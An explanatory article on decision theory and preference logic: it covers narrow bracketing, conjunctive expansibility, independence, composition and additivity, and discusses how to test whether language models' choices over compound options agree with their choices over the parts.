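# Consistency of language model choices over compound options

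## What does it mean for choices over compound options to agree with choices over their parts?

A compound option is a single option with two or more components, and whoever chooses it gets all of them. Examples are a job together with the house that goes with it, or two tasks to do one after the other. A chooser can also choose between the components one at a time, and those choices may not agree with the choices between compound options. Suppose a language model (an AI system that answers written prompts with text) picks A over B and C over D. Does it also pick A and C together over B and D together? If not, has it made a mistake? Economists, psychologists and logicians worked on these questions for human choosers long before language models existed, and most of the concepts come from their work.

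The best-known mismatch in human choices involves sums of money. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to consider two decisions together and then make both.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains | A. a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| Gains | B. a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
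| Losses | C. a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Losses | D. a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most students avoided risk when choosing between gains and took it when choosing between losses. Of the students, 73% chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C.

Because the $240 gain from A is certain, A and D together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The $750 loss from C is also certain, so B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The popular pair, A and D, is therefore $10 worse in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman offered these two totals to another 86 students as a single choice, all 86 chose the total for B and C.

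"Worse" here compares sets of odds, not individual draws. If the draws behind B and D are independent, A and D will leave someone better off than B and C 3 times in 16, when D's draw avoids the loss and B's draw pays nothing. But nobody knows the draws beforehand, and for any sum of money, B and C give at least as good a chance of ending up with that much or more. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. It makes B and C the better choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk.

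Real money does not remove the effect, though it may shrink it. Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50, told 126 new participants that one in ten of them would actually play, and still saw 60% choose A and D. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), only 28% chose A and D in a laboratory replication with real stakes, compared with about 60% when the stakes were large and hypothetical. When all four combinations were written out as totals, the share choosing A and D fell to 0% in their laboratory and 6% in their survey of the US public. In another of their survey examples, however, 29% chose the inferior total even when the totals were shown, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they do not know why.

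### Deciding each part in isolation

The students decided each part in isolation, which is called narrow bracketing. A broad bracketer instead compares the total results of all the available combinations.

Option B is option D with $1,000 added to every outcome, so the two carry the same risk. B is worth $250 on average, so a student who takes A instead gives up $10 to avoid that risk. D is worth −$750 on average, the same as the sure loss, so a student who takes D accepts the risk when avoiding it would cost nothing. For a student who chose A and D, switching to B and the sure loss would keep the risk the same and save $10.

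Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that this generalises. A person's risk premium for a gamble is its average payoff minus the certain amount that the person finds exactly as good. If adding a fixed amount to every outcome of some gamble changes that person's risk premium by more than δ, then there is a pair of independent two-way choices in which bracketing narrowly leads the person to pick one combination when another offers the same odds with δ added to every payoff. Only people whose risk premium never changes in this way, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion, always avoid this loss. The students' caution over gains and boldness over losses is one of many patterns that can lead to it.

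It is harder to establish how many people bracket narrowly, because an observer sees only their choices and has to infer both their preferences and their bracketing. The 1981 design can rule out broad bracketing but not narrow bracketing. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) addresses this by splitting each decision into parts, each with a budget to allocate, and repeating the same part in different decisions. Its experiments covered investing, sharing money between people and shopping for fictitious goods. Between 40% and 43% of subjects behaved consistently with narrow bracketing, between 0% and 15% with broad bracketing, and the rest with neither.

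Considering choices separately is not always an error. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who plays both poker and rock-paper-scissors at a game night. They can think about each game separately without doing worse, since a move in one has no effect on the payoff in the other. Problems arise when the parts interact. A person without shoes might prefer a hat to a left shoe and a scarf to a right shoe, but prefer the pair of shoes to the hat and scarf. There is nothing wrong with these preferences, even though the choice over the whole disagrees with the choices over the parts. Tversky and Kahneman's case is different because the components are sums of money that add up, and all the students agreed about the totals once they saw them.

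### Reading preferences off choices

A pairwise choice is a choice between exactly two options, such as tea or coffee. A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from what an agent chooses, not from what the agent claims to value. Someone who takes coffee when tea is equally available reveals a preference for coffee, even if they say they prefer tea.

If someone's preferences are transitive and they prefer coffee to tea and tea to water, they also prefer coffee to water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out the usual argument for requiring transitivity, the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, pays a dealer to exchange it for C, then pays to exchange C for B and B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can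 repeat the trades. The argument depends on compound options because each option she compares is a stamp together with the total she has paid so far. A critic can therefore object that her ranking of the stamps does not settle how she must rank stamps with payments attached.

Preferences over compound options can also form a cycle when preferences over their parts do not. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Schumm, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because box 1's red ball is more attractive and the other balls are equally good. It prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue ball alone. These preferences over boxes form a cycle, although within each colour the agent has only one clear preference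 and two ties.

A utility function represents an agent's preferences when it gives each option a number, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. For example, giving coffee 3, tea 2 and water 1 represents the preferences of the drinker above. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are transitive and complete, where complete means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Ellis and Freeman's tests apply this idea to data by checking whether any utility function that rises with the amount of each good could have produced the choices. For a broad bracketer, the function must give the chosen total the highest value among all attainable totals. For a narrow bracketer, it must give the option chosen in each part the highest value among the options in that part.

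These numbers represent only an order, so coffee 10, tea 2 and water 1 would describe the same drinker equally well. But when the values of tea and water are added together, they tie with coffee at 3 on the first scale and lose to it by 7 on the second. Sandomirskiy and colleagues make the general point that adding utilities that express only an order is meaningless. A complete ranking of single options therefore does not settle many comparisons between compound options. Settling them requires a further assumption, such as additivity (the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the parts).

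### Ways of making one option from several

Researchers build options out of components in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

| Kind of option | How the components join | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conjunction of states of affairs | "and" | there is a dog in the house and a cat in the house |
| Bundle of goods | "and", with amounts | two loaves and three litres of milk |
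| Sequence of tasks | "and", in an order | decode 15 strings of letters, then 15 more |
| Item with a price | "and", one component being money | a stamp, and ten cents less |
| Lottery | "or", settled by chance | $1,000 or nothing |

Strictly, a lottery is not a compound option, since the chooser ends up with only one of its components. The list includes lotteries because the theory of choice is most useful for them, and because experimenters often mix the two kinds. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's combination of A and D joins a sure gain to a lottery by "and", which produces another lottery. Under the expected utility model, the standard theory of choice under risk, the utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A lottery with a 25% chance of a left shoe and a 75% chance of a right shoe never yields a pair, so its utility doesn't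 depend on whether the shoes go together. There is no comparably standard formula for options joined by "and".

Philosophers usually treat compound options as conjunctions of states of affairs, but preferences between such states can be ambiguous. Someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that a dog and no cat is better than a cat and no dog. A cat owner may mean that having both is better than having just the cat, and a dog owner may mean that having just the dog is better than having both. Conjunctive expansion, a principle of preference logic, equates the preference with the first reading, which compares each alternative without the other.

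Economists mostly prefer to describe options as bundles of goods, written as lists of quantities. Quantities are easy to compare, but how much a good is worth depends on what the chooser will do with it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, whether an agent prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether the agent wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. A prompt that offers a language model "a crate of bricks" doesn't specify what the bricks are for.

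Earlier tasks affect later ones because workers get tired. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) paid online workers to decode strings of letters into numbers, so their options were both sequences of tasks and items with a price. Some workers chose between decoding 15 strings for $6 in total and 30 strings for a larger total. Others had to decode 15 strings anyway, had $2 coming to them, and chose between no extra strings for an extra $4 and 15 extra strings for more. The total work and pay were the same in both versions, but workers demanded an average of $2.88 more for the additional 15 strings when they saw totals and $2.07 more when they saw additions. Because the arithmetic was about as simple as 15 plus 15, Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that saving mental effort cannot justify the difference. They also prove that deciding separately and deciding jointly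 are guaranteed to lead to the same choices only when preferences are additive.

### Why ask this of language models

Saying that a language model prefers A to B means that it picks A, or picks A more often, when given the choice. It doesn't imply that the model wants A or would experience anything on getting it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people use two standards to call someone's preferences irrational: the preferences contradict one another, or they don't match what the person later enjoys or suffers. Only the first standard can be applied to a language model without first taking a view on whether it has experiences.

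Testing compound options is useful largely because there are so many of them. A model could have absorbed a ranking of a hundred single outcomes from its training text. But those outcomes form 4,950 two-part options and over 12 million pairwise choices between them, and it is very unlikely that anyone has written those comparisons down. A model whose choices over combinations agree with its choices over single outcomes is therefore extending its ranking to cases it has not seen. If they disagree, the model may have only memorized the ranking, or the value of one component may depend on the other, as with a left and a right shoe. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the particular components.

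This bears on a current dispute over whether language models have values. Many researchers had treated AI systems as having no values in a meaningful sense, but *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond parroting the biases of their training. A consistent ranking of single outcomes fits either view fairly well. The paper's analysis of expected utility goes further, but it covers options in which one of several outcomes happens, not options in which several happen together.

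*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT 25 rounds of choices. In one version, each round had 11 options. An option such as ($72, $2) gave an equal chance of receiving $72 or $2. These choices can show whether one utility function fits all the rounds, but not whether a model that chooses two things separately also chooses them together.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models the questions that psychologists had used to document human biases, which is closer to the 1981 setting. On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and the older Claude 2 gave it to one. If the same tendency held for narrow bracketing, a more capable model would not necessarily be more consistent. The result is a reason to test models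 on compound options, but it can't replace that test, because the counts combine several biases and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

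## What does conjunctive expansibility require?

An agent satisfies conjunctive expansibility if it prefers p to q exactly when it prefers p without q to q without p. In symbols:

p ≻ q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p)

Here p and q are states of affairs, p ≻ q means that the agent prefers p to q, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ↔ means "exactly when".

For a tenant looking for a flat, p could be "the flat has a balcony" and q "the flat has a garage". Conjunctive expansibility requires that she prefer a balcony to a garage if and only if she prefers a flat with a balcony and no garage to a flat with a garage and no balcony. Her opinion of flats with both or neither does not matter.

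The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the principle to Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957), where it is a postulate, and Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963), where it is one of five basic principles. Halldén added a matching postulate for ties, under which p and q are equally good exactly when p without q and q without p are equally good.

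Logicians usually call the principle conjunctive expansion, as in *Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007). "Expansion" on its own has another meaning in the theory of choice, where it concerns adding options to a menu rather than components to an option. *The logical meaning of Expansion* (Lehmann, 1999) uses it for the rule that someone who would choose an option from each of two menus would also choose it from the two menus combined. *Extending rational choice behavior* (2017) credits the economist Amartya Sen with conditions of this kind.

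Von Wright explained preference in terms of changes. Before the agent chooses, the world is in one of four states, and a preference for p over q has a meaning in each of them.

| What the tenant has now | What it means that she prefers a balcony to a garage |
| --- | --- |
| Both | She would rather lose the garage than lose the balcony |
| Only a balcony | She would rather keep it than exchange it for a garage |
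| Only a garage | She would rather exchange it for a balcony than keep it |
| Neither | She would rather gain a balcony than gain a garage |

In every row she ends up with either a balcony alone or a garage alone, which are the two outcomes on the right-hand side of the formula. Her preference between them must therefore be the same wherever she starts. People's preferences may not be, because people often treat losses differently from gains, as the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study did with money. Someone could choose a balcony over a garage when she has neither, but give up the balcony to keep the garage when she has both.

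### Contraposition

If the tenant prefers a balcony to a garage, it seems to follow that she would rather go without a garage than without a balcony. Logicians call this law contraposition: p ≻ q → ¬q ≻ ¬p. It can be proved from conjunctive expansibility in two lines.

1. If p ≻ q, then (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p).
2. But (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p) is also the expanded form of ¬q ≻ ¬p, so ¬q ≻ ¬p.

The second line applies the principle with ¬q for p and ¬p for q. "No garage, without there being no balcony" means a flat with a balcony and no garage.

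Despite this short proof, the classical systems of preference logic disagree about both laws. *Preference Logic and Its Measurement-Theoretic Semantics* (Suzuki, 2008) compares three of them by what is provable in each. The table adds Halldén's main system, Theory A, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| System | Conjunctive expansibility | Contraposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
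| Halldén, Theory A (1957) | Yes | Yes |
| Von Wright (1963) | Yes | No |
| Martin (1963) | No | Yes |
| Chisholm and Sosa (1966) | No | No |

Martin's row is possible because contraposition is the weaker law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of van Dalen's 1974 semantics in which the value of not-p is always minus the value of p. Contraposition then always holds, because if p has a higher value than q, not-q has a higher value than not-p. But this rule does not restrict the value of "p and not q", so conjunctive expansibility can still fail.

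Von Wright's row is harder to understand, since the two-line proof uses only a principle he accepted. But the proof does rely on substitution, which means replacing a letter everywhere in a law with a longer expression such as ¬q. Halldén's Theory A allows this in any law. Von Wright had to limit it because of another of his principles, amplification, under which adding an unrelated state r, or its absence, to both sides does not change a preference for p over q.

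Suppose r is "the flat has neither a balcony nor a garage", and the tenant prefers a balcony to a garage. Amplification would then imply that she prefers "a balcony, and neither a balcony nor a garage" to "a garage, and neither a balcony nor a garage". Both descriptions are impossible and therefore logically equivalent, so she would have to prefer an impossibility to itself. This violates von Wright's principle of asymmetry, which says that anyone who prefers p to q cannot also prefer q to p. He therefore required r to be a new letter that does not occur in p or q.

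However, this limit applies to r, which the proof of contraposition doesn't use. Van Benthem and colleagues state von Wright's expansion principle for any factual descriptions, including negated ones, and that is enough for the proof. Von Wright also had a technique for checking whether a preference formula is a logical truth, which begins by expanding each preference. Expanding p ≻ q and ¬q ≻ ¬p gives the same comparison, so contraposition passes the check. Suzuki's "no" for von Wright seems right only if von Wright's principle covers just single letters and those letters can't be replaced with negations.

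### Happy Greeks and unhappy Romans

Chisholm and Sosa, who wanted a logic of what is intrinsically better, rejected both laws. In their counterexamples, which Cvetković (1994) quotes in *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems*, they judge a state of affairs by the pleasure and displeasure it entails.

Chisholm and Sosa argue against contraposition by comparing happy Americans with stones. The existence of happy Americans is better than the existence of stones, because the first entails pleasure and the second entails neither pleasure nor displeasure. By contraposition, the absence of stones would have to be better than the absence of happy Americans. But neither absence entails pleasure or displeasure, so Chisholm and Sosa conclude that the absence of stones isn't better.

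Against conjunctive expansibility, they let p be "it is false that there are three happy Greeks" and q be "there are two unhappy Romans". On their view p is better than q, since q entails displeasure and p does not. The expanded comparison goes the other way:

- p without q means no three happy Greeks and no two unhappy Romans, which entails neither pleasure nor displeasure.
- q without p means two unhappy Romans and three happy Greeks, which Chisholm and Sosa count as the better state.

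They also give a case where the expanded preference holds but the simple one doesn't. It is no better for there to be stones than for there to be no happy Americans, but it is better for there to be both stones and happy Americans than for there to be neither.

These examples work because one option describes an absence. If someone rejects "there are not three happy Greeks" in von Wright's sense, they get three happy Greeks, which changes what they are choosing. When Chisholm and Sosa compare p with q directly, they leave out the Greeks' happiness. Their objection is a good one if the question is how good each state is by itself, but it has much less force when choosing which of two outcomes to bring about.

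Cvetković quotes von Wright's reply that the charge of being counterintuitive had "failed to convince" him. In *The logic of preference reconsidered*, von Wright (1972) attributed logicians' disagreement to their having several concepts of preference, which they needed to distinguish. Even his own account allowed more than one concept. Cvetković reports two definitions of preferring s to t in given circumstances, both in terms of possible worlds (complete ways things could be).

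On one definition, s is preferred to t only if every world with s but not t is better than every world with t but not s. This makes conjunctive expansibility true by definition, because worlds with both s and t are not compared.

The other definition requires that some world with s is better than some world with t, and that no world with t is better than any world with s. Taken literally, this includes worlds with both s and t. Suppose the tenant likes a flat with both features best, then one with only a balcony, then one with only a garage. The flat with both has a garage and is better than the flat with only a balcony, so by this definition she doesn't prefer a balcony to a garage. But she does prefer a balcony alone to a garage alone, so conjunctive expansibility fails. Von Wright thought both definitions reasonable and held that logic gives no grounds for choosing between them.

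### How a coherent agent can violate it

In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory of decision, people have preferences between propositions, such as "the flat has a television". The value of a proposition is the average value of the cases in which it is true, with each case weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. One can think of this value as how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. An agent with these preferences has a definite probability and value for every case and never contradicts itself, but it can still violate conjunctive expansibility.

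Imagine someone about to move into a furnished flat he hasn't seen. Let p be "it has a games console" and q be "it has a television". A console is useless to him without a television.

| What the flat has | Probability | Value to him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Console and television | 0.09 | 10 |
| Console only | 0.01 | 0 |
| Television only | 0.81 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0 |

The probability of a console is 0.1 and the probability of a television is 0.9, so the two propositions have these values:

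V(p) = (0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.1 = 9

V(q) = (0.09 × 10 + 0.81 × 1) / 0.9 = 1.9

He therefore prefers p to q. But he also prefers a television alone, worth 1, to a console alone, worth 0, so his preference reverses when each option excludes the other. This happens because a flat with a console almost certainly has a television too, while a flat with a television rarely has a console.

Both preferences are sensible. A random flat with a console would be better for him, on average, than a random flat with a television. But if he knew that one flat had only a console and the other only a television, he should take the television. Making his preferences consistent in von Wright's sense would leave him worse off in one of these choices.

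The example might suggest that violations happen only when goods work together, like a console and a television. They don't. Suppose that a balcony is worth 3 to the tenant, a garage is worth 2, and both together are worth exactly 5. Suppose also that 90% of flats have a balcony and 10% have a garage, independently of each other. Then:

V(balcony) = 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2

V(garage) = 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7

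The tenant prefers the news that a flat has a garage to the news that it has a balcony, because it almost certainly has a balcony anyway. Yet she would choose a flat with only a balcony over one with only a garage. She therefore violates the principle even though her values are additive.

### When the principle does hold

The violations disappear when p and q are equally probable. Let a be the probability of both, b the probability of p alone, and c the probability of q alone. Let x, u and w be the values of these three cases, in the same order. Jeffrey's averages are:

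V(p) = (ax + bu) / (a + b)

V(q) = (ax + cw) / (a + c)

If p and q are equally probable, then a + b = a + c, so b = c. The terms for having both are now identical in the two averages and cancel out when we subtract:

V(p) − V(q) = b(u − w) / (a + b)

As long as there is some chance of having p alone, this difference is positive exactly when u is greater than w, so the agent prefers p to q exactly when it prefers p alone to q alone. The value of having both does not affect this preference, however high or low it is. In the console example, x was 10 and determined the preference only because it carried 90% of the weight in one average and 10% in the other.

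Even with unequal probabilities, the principle holds if the value of having both lies between the values of having each alone. Suppose p alone is better than q alone. Averaging p alone with the case of both can't bring V(p) below x, and averaging q alone with the case of both can't bring V(q) above x. So a violation requires unequal probabilities and a combination that is better than both of its parts or worse than both. Neither condition is unusual. Two pleasant things are usually better together than either is alone, and two tedious jobs are usually worse.

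The principle also holds when p and q can't both be true. "Round and not square" describes the same tables as "round", so expanding the preference changes nothing. Suzuki proves a version of this in a logic based on axioms for Jeffrey's theory, where conjunctive expansibility is a theorem for options that exclude each other but not in general.

Suzuki lists contraposition as provable under the same restriction, but Jeffrey's averages do not support this. Consider a raffle ticket with three possible results.

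| Result | Probability | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trip | 0.1 | 2 |
| A voucher | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0 |

The news of winning the trip is better than the news of winning the voucher, but "not the trip" is also better than "not the voucher", which violates contraposition. "Not the voucher" leaves the trip or nothing, worth 0.1 × 2 / 0.5 = 0.4. "Not the trip" leaves the voucher or nothing, worth 0.5 × 1 / 0.9, or about 0.56. So asking which prize someone would rather win differs from asking which prize they would rather hear they had not won, even though nobody can win both.

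### Does choosing one option exclude the other?

The examples so far give two ways to understand the question "p or q?". On the exclusive reading, someone who picks p gets p but not q. On the inclusive reading, someone who picks p gets p and may or may not also get q.

In ordinary conversation, the topic often makes the reading obvious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. No table is both round and square, so the reading has to be exclusive. He was also comparing tables of about the same height, wood and price, not claiming that every round table is better than every square one.

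Prompts for language models often leave open whether choosing one option rules out the other. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a study of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, asked the models whether they wanted to do one task or another. The wording doesn't settle whether a model that picks the first task might still have to do the second one later. The tasks themselves don't settle it either, because most pairs of tasks can both be done.

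If a model reads the question as offering exactly one of the two options, conjunctive expansibility follows almost automatically. "A balcony or a garage?" then offers the same two outcomes as "a balcony and no garage, or a garage and no balcony?". Someone who answers the two questions differently can't justify this by the chance of getting both, or by how well the two go together, because neither question allows both. They have given different answers to the same choice under two descriptions. Van Dalen used the term "irrational semantics" for models of preference in which logically equivalent descriptions can have different values.

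If a language model failed in this way, the first explanation to consider would be the wording. The longer question names both things in both options, and only the word "no" distinguishes the options. A model that missed the "no" would read both as offering a balcony and a garage, differing only in the order in which the two appear. A model might also give the "no" too much weight, counting "no garage" against the first flat but overlooking the missing balcony in the second. Either way, the failure would be better evidence of how the model handles negation than of how it ranks balconies and garages.

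The exclusive reading also fits R. E. Jennings's 1967 proposal, reported by van Benthem and colleagues, that conjunctive expansion is a principle of choice rather than of preference. In a forced choice, where declining is not allowed, taking one option usually means leaving the other, but a preference doesn't have to involve giving anything up. The man moving into the furnished flat can hope for a console more than for a television without having to choose between them.

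If the model takes the question inclusively, a mismatch may be reasonable. This depends on how likely the model takes each item to be when the prompt doesn't mention it. A model could answer as if nearly every flat has a television, since that is true of many flats that people write about, and then pick the console for the same reason as the man in the example. The person who wrote the prompt may never have thought about that probability, and an observer who doesn't know it can't tell whether the two answers conflict. A prompt can remove the doubt by specifying what happens to the option the model turns down.

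### Options that overlap

Conjunctive expansibility is of little help when one option contains the other. Suppose the tenant is choosing between a balcony and a balcony with a garage. The first without the second is a flat with a balcony and no garage, which is possible. But the second without the first would be a flat with a balcony, a garage and no balcony, which is impossible. Cvetković notes that von Wright chose not to address preferences about impossible or necessary states. His logic therefore gives no guidance on whether to take something with or without an extra, which is one of the most common choices involving compound options.

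The principle can be applied to two compound options that merely share a component, but it doesn't remove that component. Suppose a tenant prefers "a balcony and a cellar" to "a garage and a cellar". Expanding this gives a preference for a balcony and a cellar without a garage over a garage and a cellar without a balcony. Both options still include a cellar, so the expansion doesn't show whether the tenant would have the same preference between flats without one.

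If the options have no component in common, expansion can make the comparison less tidy. If the tenant is choosing between "A and C" and "B and D", the expanded first option is "A and C, but not both B and D", which still allows B or D alone. To compare exactly A and C with exactly B and D, a prompt has to exclude each missing component separately.

The principle also does not connect the choice between these compound options to the choices between A and B and between C and D. It relates each comparison only to its own expanded form. The person without shoes from the earlier example can still satisfy conjunctive expansibility in every comparison, even though their choice over the whole disagrees with their choices over the parts.

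## Which other axioms tie a compound option to its parts?

Four conditions link a compound option to its parts in a way that conjunctive expansibility does not. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with a hotel guest's breakfast choices as the example.

| Condition | Formula | What it requires of the guest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | if a∧c ≻ x, then a⁺∧c ≻ x, where a⁺ is an improved a | If she takes coffee and a scone over porridge, she still does so when the coffee is better |
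| Independence | a ≻ b ↔ a∧c ≻ b∧c | She prefers coffee to tea exactly when she prefers coffee and a scone to tea and a scone |
| Composition | if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a∧c ≻ b∧d | If she prefers coffee to tea and a scone to toast, she prefers coffee and a scone to tea and toast |
| Additivity | u(a∧c) = u(a) + u(c) | If coffee is worth 3 to her and a scone 2, the two together are worth 5 |

Here u(a) is the value of a, and the components joined by ∧ do not overlap.

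### Monotonicity

An agent satisfies monotonicity if improving an option never makes the agent less inclined to choose it over a fixed alternative. To test this, an observer must know what counts as an improvement without looking at the choices being tested. More pay for the same work can safely be counted as an improvement, but a bigger breakfast can't, because the person eating it may already be full.

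If every item is better than nothing, independence implies a version of monotonicity in which adding an item always improves a bundle. For example, if a scone is better than nothing, then coffee with a scone is better than coffee alone. Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, prove this for rankings of events by likelihood, but the same formulas describe bundles of goods. Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, also defines rankings without the assumption that every item is better than nothing, so they can include chores.

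Monotonicity does not imply independence. The person without shoes from the first section can want every extra item and still prefer a hat to a left shoe, but prefer a pair of shoes to a hat and a right shoe.

### Independence

Independence requires that adding the same component to both options leave the preference between them unchanged. This is a long-standing condition in probability theory, where Bruno de Finetti applied it to rankings of events. If drawing a red ball is more likely than drawing a blue one, then drawing a red or green ball is more likely than drawing a blue or green one. The same mathematics applies to events joined by "or" and goods joined by "and", since both can be treated as sets that gain a member. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) defines the same rankings with positive utilities in place of probabilities.

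Von Wright's amplification principle is the logical form of independence:

p ≻ q ↔ (p∧r ≻ q∧r) ∧ (p∧¬r ≻ q∧¬r)

His rule that r must be a new letter corresponds to the rule that the added component must not overlap with the others. For example, a guest who prefers coffee to tea may reasonably prefer one of each to two coffees.

Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, treat independence as one of many invariance axioms, which require a preference to survive the same change to both options. The family includes the independence axiom of expected utility theory, where the change is to mix both options with the same lottery. One of their examples shows that an observer can refute independence without offering the parts separately. Someone eats one fruit a day, and x and y are two plans for the days after the first. The observer sees four choices:

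- an apple and then x, over a banana and then y
- a banana and then x, over an apple and then y
- cherries and then y, over a dragonfruit and then x
- a dragonfruit and then y, over cherries and then x

These choices contain no cycle, so some transitive ranking fits them. Now assume that putting the same fruit in front of both plans never changes the preference between them, and suppose that y is at least as good as x. Then:

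apple, x ≻ banana, y ≽ banana, x ≻ apple, y ≽ apple, x

If y were at least as good as x, the first option would be better than itself, so this person must prefer x to y. The same argument applied to the cherries and the dragonfruit implies that the person must prefer y to x. No complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence fits all four choices, although nobody asked the person to compare x with y.

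### Composition

Composition corresponds most closely to the opening question about choosing A and C over B and D. It follows from independence and transitivity:

1. Since a ≻ b, adding c to both sides gives a∧c ≻ b∧c.
2. Since c ≻ d, adding b to both sides gives b∧c ≻ b∧d.
3. By transitivity, a∧c ≻ b∧d.

If an agent violates composition, either one of the first two steps fails or transitivity does, and offering the middle option, b∧c, helps to show which. The person without shoes prefers a hat to a left shoe and a scarf to a right shoe. They would presumably also prefer the hat and scarf to the left shoe and scarf, so the first step holds. The second step fails because someone who has the left shoe wants the right shoe more than the scarf.

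The derivation works even when b and c share an item, because one can leave that item out of c, go through the steps and add it back at the end. Edelman and colleagues show that, when every item is welcome, composition holds whenever the two preferred options, a and c, do not overlap.

Maclagan also proves the converse, that composition implies independence, for complete rankings without ties, so the two axioms are equally strong for those rankings. Suppose the guest violates independence by preferring coffee to tea, but tea and a scone to coffee and a scone. Composition then implies that she prefers her two preferred options combined to her two rejected options combined, but both combinations are coffee, tea and a scone.

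This proof applies composition to options that are already compound, so a test that starts only from single items can miss the violation. The same guest may prefer a scone to toast, and coffee with a scone to tea with toast, as composition requires. Her reversal appears only when both breakfasts include the scone.

Even an agent that satisfies all these conditions has some freedom in how it ranks bundles. Suppose it ranks four items a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. There are 15 possible comparisons between two-item bundles, and independence and transitivity settle 14 of them. The ranking of single items does not settle the last one, which compares a and d with b and c. With 100 items, each group of four has one such open comparison. That makes about 3.9 million, or 32% of the more than 12 million comparisons between two-item bundles.

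### Additivity and the five-item counterexample

Additivity settles the remaining comparisons. If a is worth 10, b 6, c 5 and d 2, then a and d together are worth 12 and rank above b and c, which are worth 11. A ranking of bundles has an additive representation if each item can be assigned a number so that bundles with higher sums rank higher. Any such ranking satisfies independence, because adding the same component to two bundles adds the same number to both sums.

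De Finetti conjectured that the converse also holds, so that a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies independence always has an additive representation. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a ranking of the 32 subsets of five elements. Maclagan gives a counterexample of the same kind. With everyday items in place of her numbered elements, it includes these four preferences:

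| Preferred bundle | Rejected bundle | Sums if the items are worth 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pen, mug | lamp | 17 against 20 |
| pen, lamp | mug, scarf | 27 against 26 |
| mug, lamp | pen, radio | 30 against 29 |
| scarf, radio | pen, mug, lamp | 38 against 37 |

The pen, mug and lamp each appear twice among the preferred bundles and twice among the rejected ones, and the scarf and radio each appear once in both groups. If the items' values were additive, the two groups would have the same total value. But each preferred bundle would also have a higher value than the one it was chosen over, so the preferred group would have a higher total. Additive values therefore cannot produce these choices.

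The numbers in the last column (for the pen, mug, scarf, lamp and radio in that order) fit every row but the first. Maclagan shows that ranking all 32 bundles by their sums gives the same order, except that the lamp must swap places with the pen and mug together. The same swap must be made when the scarf, the radio or both are added to each side, so four of the 496 comparisons differ from the sums and the other 492 match.

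If the items are instead worth 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, no rejected bundle has a higher sum than the bundle preferred to it, although nine pairs of bundles tie. According to Edelman and colleagues, numbers like these exist for every five-item ranking that satisfies independence, but not for all six-item rankings that satisfy it.

The gap between independence and additivity would be very hard to detect in an experiment with five items, because a few noisy answers would hide it. If a language model's choices are clearly not additive in such a test, a failure of independence is a much more likely explanation than a ranking like Maclagan's.

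### What closes the gap

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found that a ranking that satisfies independence has an additive representation exactly when it also satisfies the cancellation conditions for lists of comparisons of every length. A cancellation condition forbids the ranking from containing a list in which each item appears as often in the preferred bundles as in the rejected ones and at least one preference is strict.

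Edelman and colleagues note that independence already guarantees the conditions for lists of two and three comparisons. Lists of four are the first to add a requirement, so the counterexample needs four rows. With fewer than five items, independence alone is enough. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the full set of conditions as an infinite list of axioms. Maclagan mentions the open problem of exactly how long a list a given number of items might require.

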